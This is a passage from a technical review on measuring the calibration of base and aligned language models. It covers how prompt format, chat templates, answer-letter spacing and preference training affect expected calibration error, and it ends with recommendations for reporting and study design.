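| Nakkiran and colleagues | Open question, answered in one of three styles | Share of sampled replies with the same meaning | Only base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated |
| Xiao and colleagues | Request for a single letter, plus a system prompt for Llama models | Answer letter, as a share of the four letters | Aligned models had ECEs of 14.2 to 20.1 points |

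### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

A model's token confidence can be low because several options seem plausible or because the reply might begin with words such as "Let's think step by step" instead of a letter. He et al. call the first kind of uncertainty "answer uncertainty" and the second "format uncertainty".

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ an answer letter, and $F$ the format in which the reply begins with a letter. If every possible reply belongs to exactly one format, then

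$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, F)\,P(F \mid x)$$

Here $P(F \mid x)$ is the total probability of all replies that begin with a letter, and $P(y \mid x, F)$ is the model's confidence in one option given that format. Their product is the raw probability of that option's letter. Dividing it by $P(F \mid x)$ leaves the confidence in the option.

The invented example in the table shows how this can reverse a comparison. Each model is right on 70% of the questions and equally confident in all its answers.

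| Model | Confidence in the option | Chance of starting with a letter | Raw confidence | ECE, raw | ECE, letters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 70% | 50% | 35% | 35 | 0 |
| Base, five examples | 70% | 100% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned | 85% | 100% | 85% | 15 | 15 |

Alignment seems to lower ECE by 20 points with raw probabilities and no solved examples, but it raises ECE by 15 points with the letters alone.

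He et al. used raw probabilities, and their results follow this pattern. They compared Llama 1 and Llama 2 base models with their aligned versions, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, on seven tasks. On MMLU without solved examples, the base models assigned little total probability to the answer letters, so they were underconfident. Adding five examples raised that total and brought confidence close to accuracy. The aligned models already tended to start their answers with a letter, and they were overconfident with or without examples.

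In some tests without examples, an aligned model had a lower ECE than its base version. The base model's error came partly from the low probability it gave to starting its answer with a letter, so the lower ECE doesn't mean that alignment improved the model's judgement of the options.

The researchers also ended some prompts with an opening parenthesis, so the model only had to continue with a letter. This fixed much of the answer's format before the evaluator read the letter's probability. With the parenthesis added, the difference between base models prompted with and without solved examples was much smaller.

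This account assumes that a base model's confidence is well calibrated once the format is settled. Of the models tested, Llama 2 70B fitted this assumption best. *Mind the Gap* provides a separate check. It compares only the four answer letters, which removes uncertainty about format. That left solved examples almost nothing to correct, so they hardly changed the already low ECE of the base Llama 3.1 8B.

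A chat template can also change format uncertainty. When He et al. put the aligned models' prompts into a conversation format without solved examples, the models were underconfident with options labelled "A" and overconfident with options labelled "(A)". With five solved examples, ECE was similar with and without the conversation format. Sanz-Guerrero et al. tested newer models without examples and found a small average increase in ECE.

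### Letters or the full text of each option

Oh and Hwang compared base and aligned versions of seven models. One of their methods adds up the scores of all the tokens in an option's text instead of using the option's letter. With this method, ECE fell after alignment in some cases, including Olmo 7B and Qwen 72B on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU.

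They then used static calibration error (SCE), which calculates a separate calibration error for each option position and averages the results. SCE can detect errors that cancel out in ECE. Suppose a model chooses between A and B, always with 70% confidence, and picks each letter equally often. It is right on 50% of the questions where it picks A and 90% of those where it picks B. Overall it is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but its SCE is 20 points.

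Where ECE had fallen, SCE rose or hardly changed, but this result depended on how the researchers scored the options. Many options share most of their words, so another method scored each option by its lowest-scoring token alone. With that method, SCE fell by 1% to 6% for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on two tests. When the researchers scored the option letters instead, SCE rose for every model on every task.

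Oh and Hwang conclude that alignment consistently harms calibration under strict conditions. SCE is stricter because it exposes biases toward particular positions, but letter scoring is not clearly a stricter version of text scoring. Letter scoring measures how a model chooses from a labelled list, while text scoring measures the probability the model assigns to each answer's wording. Alignment could affect the two differently. Oh and Hwang also report relative changes, so a rise from 1 to 2 points counts as much as a rise from 10 to 20.

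### Open answers and reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. They sampled several replies to each question, used another language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and grouped the answers by meaning. If 70% of the replies mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, so uncertainty about wording does not lower this figure.

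One study tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets and asked for a single word, a full sentence, or reasoning followed by an answer. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Aligned models were not reliably calibrated in any style.

One explanation starts from the goal of pre-training, which is to predict text well. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%. It would predict the correct answers better if it gave its top answer less probability on those questions. Pre-training should remove errors that are this easy to correct, but only if the model can estimate from the question alone how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is plausible for a short factual answer. It is less plausible when the model reasons first, because the answer may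 depend on steps it has not yet written.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is possible. They support the link to actual pre-training with weaker theoretical results and with experiments. Their theory gives no reason to expect an aligned model to be calibrated, but it doesn't predict that every aligned model will be miscalibrated.

If a researcher lets the aligned model reason but makes the base model answer immediately, part of the calibration gap between them may come from reasoning rather than from alignment. Reasoning also raised the ECE of the base Llama 3.1 8B in *Mind the Gap*.

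### Which part of alignment does the damage?

Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 1 7B on instructions from either Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, or OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. Instruction tuning generally raised ECE, and Alpaca raised it more than OpenAssistant did. They suggest this is because Alpaca's examples are less varied.

On MMLU, however, the model trained on OpenAssistant had a lower ECE than the base model after one pass through the data, though its calibration worsened quickly with further passes. Training on Alpaca with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, also lowered ECE at first. So the apparent effect of alignment can reverse as training continues, even with the same prompt.

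RLHF after instruction tuning made little further difference. He et al. found a different pattern in two existing series of models. For Mistral 7B, confidence on MMLU stayed the same during instruction tuning, then rose sharply during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. For Llama 1 7B, confidence rose during both instruction tuning and RLHF.

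Several differences could explain this disagreement. Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to a model that instruction tuning had already made less calibrated, and they used LoRA, which had limited the damage from instruction tuning. They also gave the model five solved examples, while He and colleagues gave none in this test.

LoRA does not always protect calibration. He and colleagues used it to train Llama 1 7B on a simple artificial task, choosing the option that contained a particular word. They varied what the training rewarded:

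| Training target | Instruction tuning | DPO | Calibration on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | Learn to begin with "(" | Prefer "(A)" to "It's (A)" | Close to the base model with solved examples |
| Choice only | Learn the correct letter | Prefer the correct letter, with the same format | Overconfident |
| Both | Learn "(" and the letter | Prefer the correct letter and the format | Overconfident |

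DPO on the choice alone caused the most overconfidence. The task taught the model nothing about the subjects in MMLU, so learning to pick letters was enough to make it overconfident on unrelated questions. DPO on the format alone raised accuracy on the artificial task from 70% to 96% without harming calibration on MMLU. These results are the best evidence that changes in answer uncertainty, rather than format uncertainty, cause the overconfidence, but they come from one small model.

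Xiao and colleagues suggest why preference training has this effect. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a model trained on such comparisons may come to favour the preferred reply almost every time. They call this "preference collapse" and argue that it spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. This fits the DPO results on letter choice but doesn't explain why instruction tuning alone can also harm calibration.

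### One temperature does not fit every task

The temperature that best corrects an aligned model shows how much its probabilities have sharpened. He et al. estimated this temperature for Llama 2 Chat 70B by matching the model's probabilities to those of its base version. It ranged from 1.25 on OpenbookQA, a set of school science questions, to 3.62 on a test of recognising toxic comments. The harm measured on one task is therefore a poor estimate of the harm on another.

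The differences are also large within MMLU. Before correction, the same model's ECE was 5.1 points on high school government and politics and 37.3 on moral scenarios. The fixed temperature of 2.5 from Kadavath and colleagues lowered ECE in 42 of the 57 subjects and raised it in the other 15, all of which had an original ECE below 16 points.

Luo and colleagues also matched the aligned model to a base model, choosing a separate temperature for each subject. They used only questions on which both models chose the same option. When the models disagree, the base model's confidence applies to its own answer, so matching it would make the aligned model underconfident. For the aligned Gemma 3 12B, their method lowered average ECE from 23.7 to 8.6 points, compared with 9.8 for temperatures fitted to correct answers.

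These figures average the ECEs of 57 separate subjects, so chance affects them more than it affects an ECE for the whole test. MMLU has about 246 questions per subject. A perfectly calibrated model that spread that many answers evenly over eight confidence bins would have an average ECE of about 6 points. Chance could therefore explain much of the remaining 8.6 points, but not the original 23.7.

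### When one space reverses the comparison

The appendix of *Mind the Gap* compares four pairs of base and aligned models. For Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag, whether alignment appears to harm or improve calibration depends on the space before the answer letter. With the space separate from the letter, ECE was 4.9 points in the base version and 6.4 in the aligned version. With the space joined to the letter, it was 2.6 in the base version and 1.9 in the aligned version.

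The next table shows the aligned model's ECE minus the base model's. In each cell, the first number is for a separate space and the second for a joined one. A plus sign means the aligned model was worse calibrated.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +1.6 / +3.3 | +2.4 / +3.7 | +12.9 / +18.6 | +11.4 / +11.5 |
| ARC Challenge | +0.5 / +0.2 | +0.6 / −0.9 | +5.5 / +9.1 | +4.4 / +3.9 |
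| ARC Easy | −1.2 / −1.7 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1.8 / +4.0 | +1.0 / +0.7 |
| HellaSwag | +1.5 / −0.7 | +0.4 / −1.8 | +14.3 / +19.0 | +7.0 / +5.6 |
| OpenbookQA | −0.5 / +1.4 | +0.8 / −0.6 | +6.3 / +9.6 | +2.9 / +2.1 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.9 / +1.2 | −2.0 / +0.5 | +5.4 / +9.7 | +7.8 / +9.1 |

Changing the spacing reverses whether alignment raises or lowers ECE in seven of the 24 comparisons, all of them for Llama 3.1 and none on MMLU. For the 70B model, the effect reverses on every other test. On ARC Easy, the aligned 8B model had lower ECE than the base model with either spacing. Gemma and Mistral were worse calibrated after alignment in every case.

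In the seven reversals, the gap between the base and aligned models never exceeds 2 points. The study tested whether the space changed each model's ECE, but not the differences between base and aligned models. Some of the gaps could easily be due to chance. OpenbookQA has only 500 questions, so even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of 2 or 3 points. HellaSwag's differences are more credible because it has 10,003 questions, but the aligned 8B model's advantage there is only 0.7 points.

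These comparisons also mix the effect of alignment with the effect of the prompt. The base models received plain text, while the aligned models received a chat template and a system prompt with instructions to reply only in the form "Answer: X". Part of each gap in the table may therefore come from the prompt.

### One model, three calibration errors

Three studies from one research group report very different ECEs for the same aligned models on MMLU: the spacing study, *Mind the Gap*; the chat-template study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues; and the date study, *Dating the Model*. All three used a chat template, began the assistant's turn with "Answer:", and calculated ECE with ten equal-width bins.

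| Aligned model | Spacing study, space joined | Chat-template study | Date study, no date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9 | 10.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.4 | 42.1 | 44.4 |

For all three models, the ECE in the spacing study is at most half that in either of the other studies. Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same accuracy in each study (68.7%, 69.1% and 67.0%), so the difference in its ECE must come mainly from its confidence. In the spacing study, its mean confidence cannot have been above 72.5%. In the date study, it was about 82% if the model was overconfident throughout.

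The studies differ in several ways:

| Choice | Spacing study | Chat-template study | Date study |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Requires the reply "Answer: X" and nothing else | None shown | No task instruction |
| Instruction in the user's turn | None | Answer the multiple-choice question | None |
| Options counted | Chosen option | All four, according to the paper | Chosen option |
| Questions | 14,042 | Probably 285 | 14,042 listed, but probably 285 |

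The number of answer options each study counted when computing ECE cannot explain the gap. The chat-template study's Brier scores suggest that it counted only the chosen option, in which case the studies used the same method. If it counted all four, that would normally have lowered its ECE.

A smaller sample cannot easily explain the gap either. With 285 questions, chance might add a few points to the ECE of a well-calibrated model, but not the 22 to 24 points that separate the results for Gemma. The choice of questions could still matter, because ECE varied widely between subjects for Llama 2 Chat. If the smaller samples had the same number of questions from each subject, they would weight the subjects differently from the full test.

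The strict system prompt is a plausible cause. In Kim and Kang's experiment, asking for a short guess had a large effect on token ECE, although their models wrote short answers instead of choosing letters. The six system prompts in *Dating the Model* made little difference, but none specified the form of the reply. The study that used the strict prompt also used the full set of questions, so the published results don't isolate the effect of either. Differences in software could also contribute. Running all three prompts on the same questions would show how much the wording matters.

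### Which findings survive a change of format?

On MMLU, the aligned versions of the recent models in these studies (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Mistral) had higher ECEs than their base versions whenever the evaluator compared only the probabilities of the answer letters. Two studies with different prompts found this for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 4B. Outside MMLU, the increase is clear for Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B, but not for Llama 3.1.

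The size of the effect changes when the base and aligned models get the same prompt. The table shows how many points alignment appears to add to the MMLU ECE of three models. Only the third column uses the same prompt for the base and aligned versions.

| Model | Spacing study, space separate | Spacing study, space joined | Chat-template study, both in plain text | Chat-template study, only aligned in template |
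|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.9 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 36.0 |

Gemma 3 4B has the largest increase in every column. The larger Llama model is worse affected than the smaller one in the spacing study but less affected in the chat-template study. Large differences between models can therefore persist when the format changes, but differences of a few points may not.

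The claim that base models are well calibrated holds best for large models that answer directly, when solved examples or the way confidence is calculated remove uncertainty about the format. It often fails for raw letter probabilities without examples, and for answers that follow reasoning. A base model can also have a low ECE without knowing much. Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on MMLU. All were only slightly more accurate than guessing, but ECE fell steadily with model size because the larger models were less confident in their guesses.

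The evidence that alignment harms calibration comes mostly from measurements of token confidence and the share of sampled answers. Aligned models can also state their confidence, and Tian and colleagues often found that this stated confidence was better calibrated than the share of sampled answers. Kim and Kang's scoring contexts affected base models less than aligned ones, so a new prompt can change the measured calibration gap between them without any change in training.

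## What checks does a calibration claim need?

Anyone who publishes a calibration figure should describe the input precisely enough for another researcher to rebuild it token by token. They should also explain how they turned the model's output into a confidence value and a grade. A claim about training, such as "alignment harms calibration", also needs results from several prompt formats, because the result can change with the format.

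### Publish the exact input

A calibration claim should specify what text each model's chat template added, as well as whether the test used the released template. Kim and Kang used the released templates and gave these models the same user message, but their appendix shows that the text around it differed. The Qwen 2.5 template inserts a system prompt that names the model and its maker. The Ministral 3 template inserts a long system prompt with an unfilled slot for the date, while the Llama 3 and Mistral 7B templates insert no system prompt. With reasoning turned off, Qwen 3.5's reply starts with an empty reasoning block.

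The simplest remedy is to publish one complete input per model, with every special token visible. EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting*, a guide from the research group that maintains lm-evaluation-harness, describes an option that prints the prompts for the first few questions.

Researchers should also give the software version, because the same command can send the model different text after an update. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, lists a change in version 0.4.6 that breaks compatibility with earlier versions. It alters the separator before the answer in multiple-choice tests that use a chat template. Version 0.4.10 removed a stray leading space from MMLU-Pro. Sutawika and colleagues also report that, until version 0.4.12, released in May 2026, the answers to MMLU-Pro's solved examples could end up in the user's turn when the template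 was on.

A calibration report should state how the evaluator handled the date in the chat template. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues advise removing the date and leaving the rest of the template unchanged, or else fixing the date and reporting it. Any fixed date will do, since they found none that consistently helped. Testing two models on the same day does not cancel the effect, because a date that raises one model's accuracy is about as likely to lower the other's as to raise it. If a provider adds the date on its own servers, the evaluator can repeat the test on several days and report the spread of results.

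For multiple-choice tests, the report should also give the token ID of each scored letter, which shows whether the token includes the space before the letter. *Mind the Gap* recommends joining the space to the letter and comparing models only in that form. The IDs at least let readers tell whether two studies made the same choice.

### State how confidence and correctness were measured

Some measurement choices matter much more than others. Kim and Kang compared the ECE of stated confidence with the ECE of token confidence, then changed one choice at a time. The table shows how far the gap between the two ECEs moved on average, in points.

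| Choice | Token confidence read after the bare question | Token confidence read in the "Guess:" context |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match instead of looser grading | 18.1 | 0.5 |
| First token only instead of the whole answer | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Another estimator of ECE | up to 2.7 | up to 1.0 |

Moving from one context to the other changed the gap by 28.7 points, more than any choice in the table. If space is short, a paper should report the full scoring context first and the details of the ECE estimator last. The estimator still matters when the claimed difference is only a point or two.

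When confidence comes from answer letters, a calibration report should state whether it uses a letter's raw probability or its share of the total probability for all the letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend the share because it is easier to compare between studies, and suggest reporting how much ECE changes with the raw probability. The report should also include the letters' total probability, because the share doesn't show whether the model was likely to write something else.

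Software that returns only the most likely tokens can also miss some answer letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee requested the top 200 tokens, but all ten letters appeared for only 78.6% of MMLU-Pro questions. The missing letters had negligible probability in their tests, but a shorter list could leave out more.

A calibration claim should include the rule for extracting answers along with the prompt, since a rule that suits one format can misread most answers in another. Karmakar and Chatterjee also advise keeping every reply in full, so that others can regrade it with a better rule.

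A study of stated confidence should report, for each model, test and prompt, the percentage of replies that contained a readable number. Suppose the software can read 80% of replies and finds an ECE of 10 points among them. If the other 20% had contained readable numbers, the overall ECE could have been anywhere from 0 to 28 points. With 98% readable, the range would be 7.8 to 11.8 points. The ends of these ranges are extreme cases, but the 80% cut-off Karmakar and Chatterjee used leaves room for a large error.

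It also helps to test whether the rule for extracting probabilities from replies affects the result. When Kim and Kang's software found no labelled probability, it took the first number between 0 and 1 in the reply. This happened in 331 of 19,604 cases, and dropping them changed the main result by only 0.1 points.

A calibration claim should report accuracy, mean confidence and AUROC alongside ECE, because ECE alone cannot show what a format changed. These figures need no extra model runs.

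### Where the two checklists differ

Kim and Kang's paper and Karmakar and Chatterjee's paper each end with a list of things to report. The table pairs similar items from the two lists.

| Subject | Kim and Kang | Karmakar and Chatterjee |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Full prompts for writing and for scoring the answer, with chat template and decoding method | Prompt template |
| Token confidence | How the probabilities of several tokens are combined | Raw probability or share of the labels' total |
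| Grading | Rule for correctness and answer format | Exact rule for extracting the answer, with full replies kept |
| Answer being rated | Same answer for both kinds of confidence; source and wording if supplied | Not listed |
| Measures | AUROC beside ECE, with the estimator and bins | Mean stated confidence minus accuracy |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals | Not listed |
| Unreadable replies | Not listed | Share readable for each model, test and prompt |
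| Several prompts | Not listed | Two requests for confidence; accuracy range over a fixed set of prompts |

The two lists differ because the papers studied different things. Kim and Kang compared two kinds of confidence in the same answer, so their checks ensure that both describe that answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee audited models over many prompts, where the main risks were unreadable replies and scoring errors. Both papers also report more than their lists require. Kim and Kang give their lowest share of readable replies, 89.8%, and Karmakar and Chatterjee calculate bootstrap intervals.

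The lists also differ in their advice on which prompt to use. Karmakar and Chatterjee want results from more than one prompt. Kim and Kang argue that no scoring context is neutral, so the choice of prompt should depend on the intended use.

A study could follow either list and still omit the date, the software version, the number of questions, or whether ECE covers all options or only the chosen one. Each of these omissions has made published figures harder to compare. The lists work best together, with these four items added.

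### A crossed design for base and aligned models

To find out how alignment affects calibration, researchers should test the base and aligned models both with and without the chat template, which gives four conditions. $E$ denotes the ECE in a condition, with B or A for the base or aligned model and P or T for plain text or the template.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $E_{AP} - E_{BP}$ | Effect of alignment in plain text |
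| $E_{AT} - E_{BT}$ | Effect of alignment in the template |
| $E_{BT} - E_{BP}$ | Effect of the template on the base model |
| $E_{AT} - E_{AP}$ | Effect of the template on the aligned model |
| $(E_{AT} - E_{BT}) - (E_{AP} - E_{BP})$ | How much the template changes the effect of alignment |
| $E_{AT} - E_{BP}$ | Alignment and template together |

Many studies report only the last row, the aligned model in its template against the base model in plain text. That difference can be split in two ways:

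$$E_{AT} - E_{BP} = (E_{AP} - E_{BP}) + (E_{AT} - E_{AP}) = (E_{BT} - E_{BP}) + (E_{AT} - E_{BT})$$

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the first split in their chat-template study. The second split requires the base model's result with the template, which they did not measure.

Each prompt format may be unfamiliar to either the base model or the aligned one, so neither format gives the "true" effect of alignment on calibration. If calibration is worse after alignment in both formats, the claim that alignment harms calibration doesn't depend on which format is fair.

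A base model's vocabulary may lack the special tokens that a chat template uses. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* include a function that copies a template from another model, adds any missing tokens and enlarges the embedding table. The base model was not trained on these new tokens, so a high ECE might reflect the untrained tokens rather than the conversation layout. Testing a third layout, with the roles written as ordinary words such as "User:" and "Assistant:", would help separate the two explanations.

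The wording must stay the same when the template changes. In lm-evaluation-harness, turning on the template changes the special tokens and the space before the answer. It also puts each solved example in its own pair of turns, according to the program's *Chat Templates* guide. To measure only the effect of the special tokens, an evaluator has to undo the other two changes. One setting puts the examples back into a single turn.

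Each of the four conditions should then use the same set of wordings, which could vary the instruction, the option labels and the number of solved examples. Recording the total probability of the answer letters in every condition also helps to separate what He and colleagues call answer uncertainty from format uncertainty.

With five wordings, the design needs 20 runs for each pair of models, or 280,840 prompts on the full MMLU test. The model processes each prompt once and generates no text, so the runs take far less compute than they would with written reasoning.

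### An example with five formats

Suppose researchers measure the ECE of a base model and its aligned version in five formats. The numbers are invented.

| Format | Base | Aligned | Aligned minus base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | +8 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mean | 5.4 | 9.0 | +3.6 |

The aligned model has the higher ECE in four of the five formats. The differences have a standard deviation of 3.36 points, so the standard error of their mean is $3.36/\sqrt{5} = 1.50$ points. With five differences, a 95% interval for the mean extends 2.78 standard errors on each side, from about −0.6 to 7.8 points. This is some evidence that alignment harms calibration, but it is inconclusive because the interval includes zero.

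When a researcher tests each model in only one format, the result can depend heavily on which formats they choose. Alignment seems to add 9 points of calibration error when the base model is tested in format 1 and the aligned model in format 3, but to remove 2 points when the base model is tested in format 4 and the aligned model in format 2. Of the 25 possible format pairings, three make the aligned model look better calibrated.

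Researchers should decide how to calculate the interval before seeing the data. If they ignored the pairing and treated the ten figures as two separate groups, the interval would be about 0.5 to 6.7 points, which excludes zero. Pairing usually narrows an interval by removing variation that both models share, but here it widens the interval because the formats that raise one model's ECE tend slightly to lower the other's. Real formats may also affect models differently. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that Melanie Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models in how well each template worked, although that result concerned accuracy.

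More formats would help. If ten formats gave the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from 1.2 to 6.0 points.

### Why resampling the questions misses variation between formats

Many studies calculate an interval by resampling the questions. This bootstrap estimates how much the result would change with different questions and the same prompt. It can't estimate how much the result would change with a different prompt, because every resampled answer came from the same prompt.

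Suppose the difference in ECE within each format of the example has a standard error of 0.4 points, which is plausible for a test as large as MMLU. A study that used only format 3 would report a difference of 8 points (interval 7.2 to 8.8), while one that used only format 4 would report −1 point (interval −1.8 to −0.2). Both results would be statistically clear, but they would contradict each other. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the width of both intervals and make the contradiction look stronger.

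If every format uses the same questions, the variance of the mean difference $\bar{d}$ is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{d}) \approx \frac{\sigma_f^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q}$$

Here $F$ is the number of formats and $Q$ is the number of questions. The first term comes from variation between formats and the second from variation between questions. A question-level bootstrap estimates only the second term. In the example, a study with one format would report a standard error of 0.4 points, although the uncertainty in generalizing to other formats is about 3.4 points.

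By default, lm-evaluation-harness uses 100,000 resamples when it bootstraps standard errors, but no number of resamples from a run with one prompt format can show how the score varies between formats.

Researchers can resample both formats and questions, but with only five formats the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow. An ordinary interval over the five differences, as above, is safer, but it still assumes that the five formats are a fair sample of the formats the claim is about. If a researcher picked five minor variations of one prompt, the interval applies only to prompts like that one.

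### Which format should a study use?

Researchers can measure calibration with one standard format, each model's best format, a range of formats, or the prompt of a real product. This choice alone can determine the result, as the five-format example shows.

| Choice | Base | Aligned | Difference | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard format, if it is format 3 | 4 | 12 | +8 | 1 |
| Best format for each model | 3 | 7 | +4 | 5, plus 1 on new questions |
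| Average over all five | 5.4 | 9.0 | +3.6 | 5 |
| Product's prompt, if it is format 4 | 9 | 8 | −1 | 1, repeated after each change |

**Using one standard format** takes little compute and makes results from different groups comparable. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters for accuracy. On a science test, one leaderboard reported nearly equal scores for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, 59.4% and 60.2%, while Llama 3's model card reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Both used 25 solved examples, but the leaderboard scored the text of each answer option and the model card scored the option letters.

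OLMES is a fully documented standard for ten multiple-choice tests. It fixes the words "Question:" and "Answer:" for most tests, five hand-picked solved examples, and letter labels preceded by a space, so that the label in the list and the final answer are the same token. In *Mind the Gap*, adding such spaces did not clearly improve the calibration of Llama 3.1 8B, but a fixed rule is useful even if it is not the best one.

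OLMES has three gaps as a standard for calibration. First, Gu and colleagues designed it for base models, so it doesn't specify how to use a chat template. Second, it allows smaller models to be scored by the text of each option, and on some tests it divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability after "Answer:" alone. That ratio can exceed 1, so using it as a confidence requires a further rule. Third, OLMES samples 1,000 questions from most tests that have more than 1,500, because prompt format generally affects accuracy more than the extra questions would. But with 1,000 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 2 points by chance, so calibration studies have more reason to use the full test.

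The defaults of lm-evaluation-harness are another possible standard, and many researchers use them without deciding to. The chat template is off by default, and the program prints a warning if the template is off and the model's settings contain "inst" or "chat". Aligned models with other names, such as Gemma 3 4B IT or Qwen3.5 9B, would not trigger the warning.

Even the default layout of solved examples depends on which function the evaluator calls. With the chat template on, the program's main function puts each example in separate turns, while the lower-level function puts them all in one user turn. In Hugging Face's Lighteval, the system prompt and the chat-template switch are part of the model's configuration, according to *Refacto and remove bloated code (#709)*. Reporting "default settings" is therefore not enough for either program.

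A standard format can also happen to suit one model better than another. In the example, a reader would not know that format 3 gives the largest difference of the five.

Using **each model's best format** avoids penalising a model for an unsuitable prompt and resembles what a careful developer would do. But the lowest of several measured ECEs is partly low by chance. If five formats all have a true ECE of 5 points and each measurement has an independent standard error of 1 point, the lowest measurement will average 3.8 points. The researcher therefore needs to choose the format on one set of questions, measure its ECE on another, and try the same number of formats for every model.

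EleutherAI's troubleshooting guide tells users to check that the chat template is on if an aligned model performs worse than expected. This is sensible advice for finding mistakes, but in a comparison, checking only the models that fall short of expectations is a mild form of choosing formats by their results.

**A range of formats** suits claims about models or training, because such claims are not meant to apply to only one prompt. It costs more, but there are ways to reduce the cost for accuracy. Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, which estimates a model's accuracy with each of 100 templates on MMLU for about the cost of testing two templates in full. It spreads a limited number of tests evenly over templates and questions, then fits a model such as

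$$\Pr(\text{template } i \text{ gets question } j \text{ right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ describes how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. PromptEval uses the real results where it has them and the fitted probabilities elsewhere. From the 100 estimates it reports, for example, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret these as the accuracy for a user with no experience of writing prompts, the typical accuracy, and the accuracy an expert prompt writer could reach.

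PromptEval can't estimate ECE the way it estimates accuracy, because accuracy is an average of separate results for each question, while ECE depends on all the answers in a bin together. Testing only a few questions per template doesn't work either, because with 100 questions, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of 7 points or more. PromptEval could in principle estimate the Brier score for many templates, since it can handle scores in a fixed range and the Brier score is an average over questions that always lies between 0 and 1. However, Maia Polo and colleagues demonstrated PromptEval on benchmark performance, not calibration. Its formula also assumes that a template makes every question easier or harder by the same amount on the formula's scale. A bias toward the letter B breaks this assumption, because it helps only on questions where B is correct.

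For ECE, the practical option is currently to run a moderate number of formats on the full set of questions. The result depends on which formats the researcher includes, so the researcher should fix the list in advance and publish it in full.

Decisions about a product, such as when to send an answer to a human, should use calibration measured with that product's own prompt. Corrections and thresholds from another prompt may fail in the product. Kim and Kang add that when software checks answers from another source, developers should calibrate the software on answers from that source. One run takes little compute, but the developer needs graded questions that resemble real use and must repeat the test whenever the prompt or model changes. Outsiders often can't see a product's full prompt, and the result shows little about how the model would behave in other settings.

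The strongest design for testing a claim that alignment harms calibration is therefore the crossed design with several wordings, plus one standard format so that others can compare their results. For a product, calibration under the developer's own prompt matters most, even if the model scores well in a standard format.

### What recent model reports disclose

Recent model reports rarely include calibration results, let alone the prompt format used to measure them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the nine releases they checked, which include DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They describe the review as an illustration, not a complete survey, and may have missed isolated cases. They cite the older *GPT-4 Technical Report* as an exception, but its calibration chart does not show the prompts.

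Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, that leaderboards add a column for it, and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in the method. Most benchmarks already provide the necessary confidence value and grade for each answer. However, if developers reported scores measured with their own formats, differences of several points could reflect the formats instead of the models. Each entry would therefore also need a link to its exact input.
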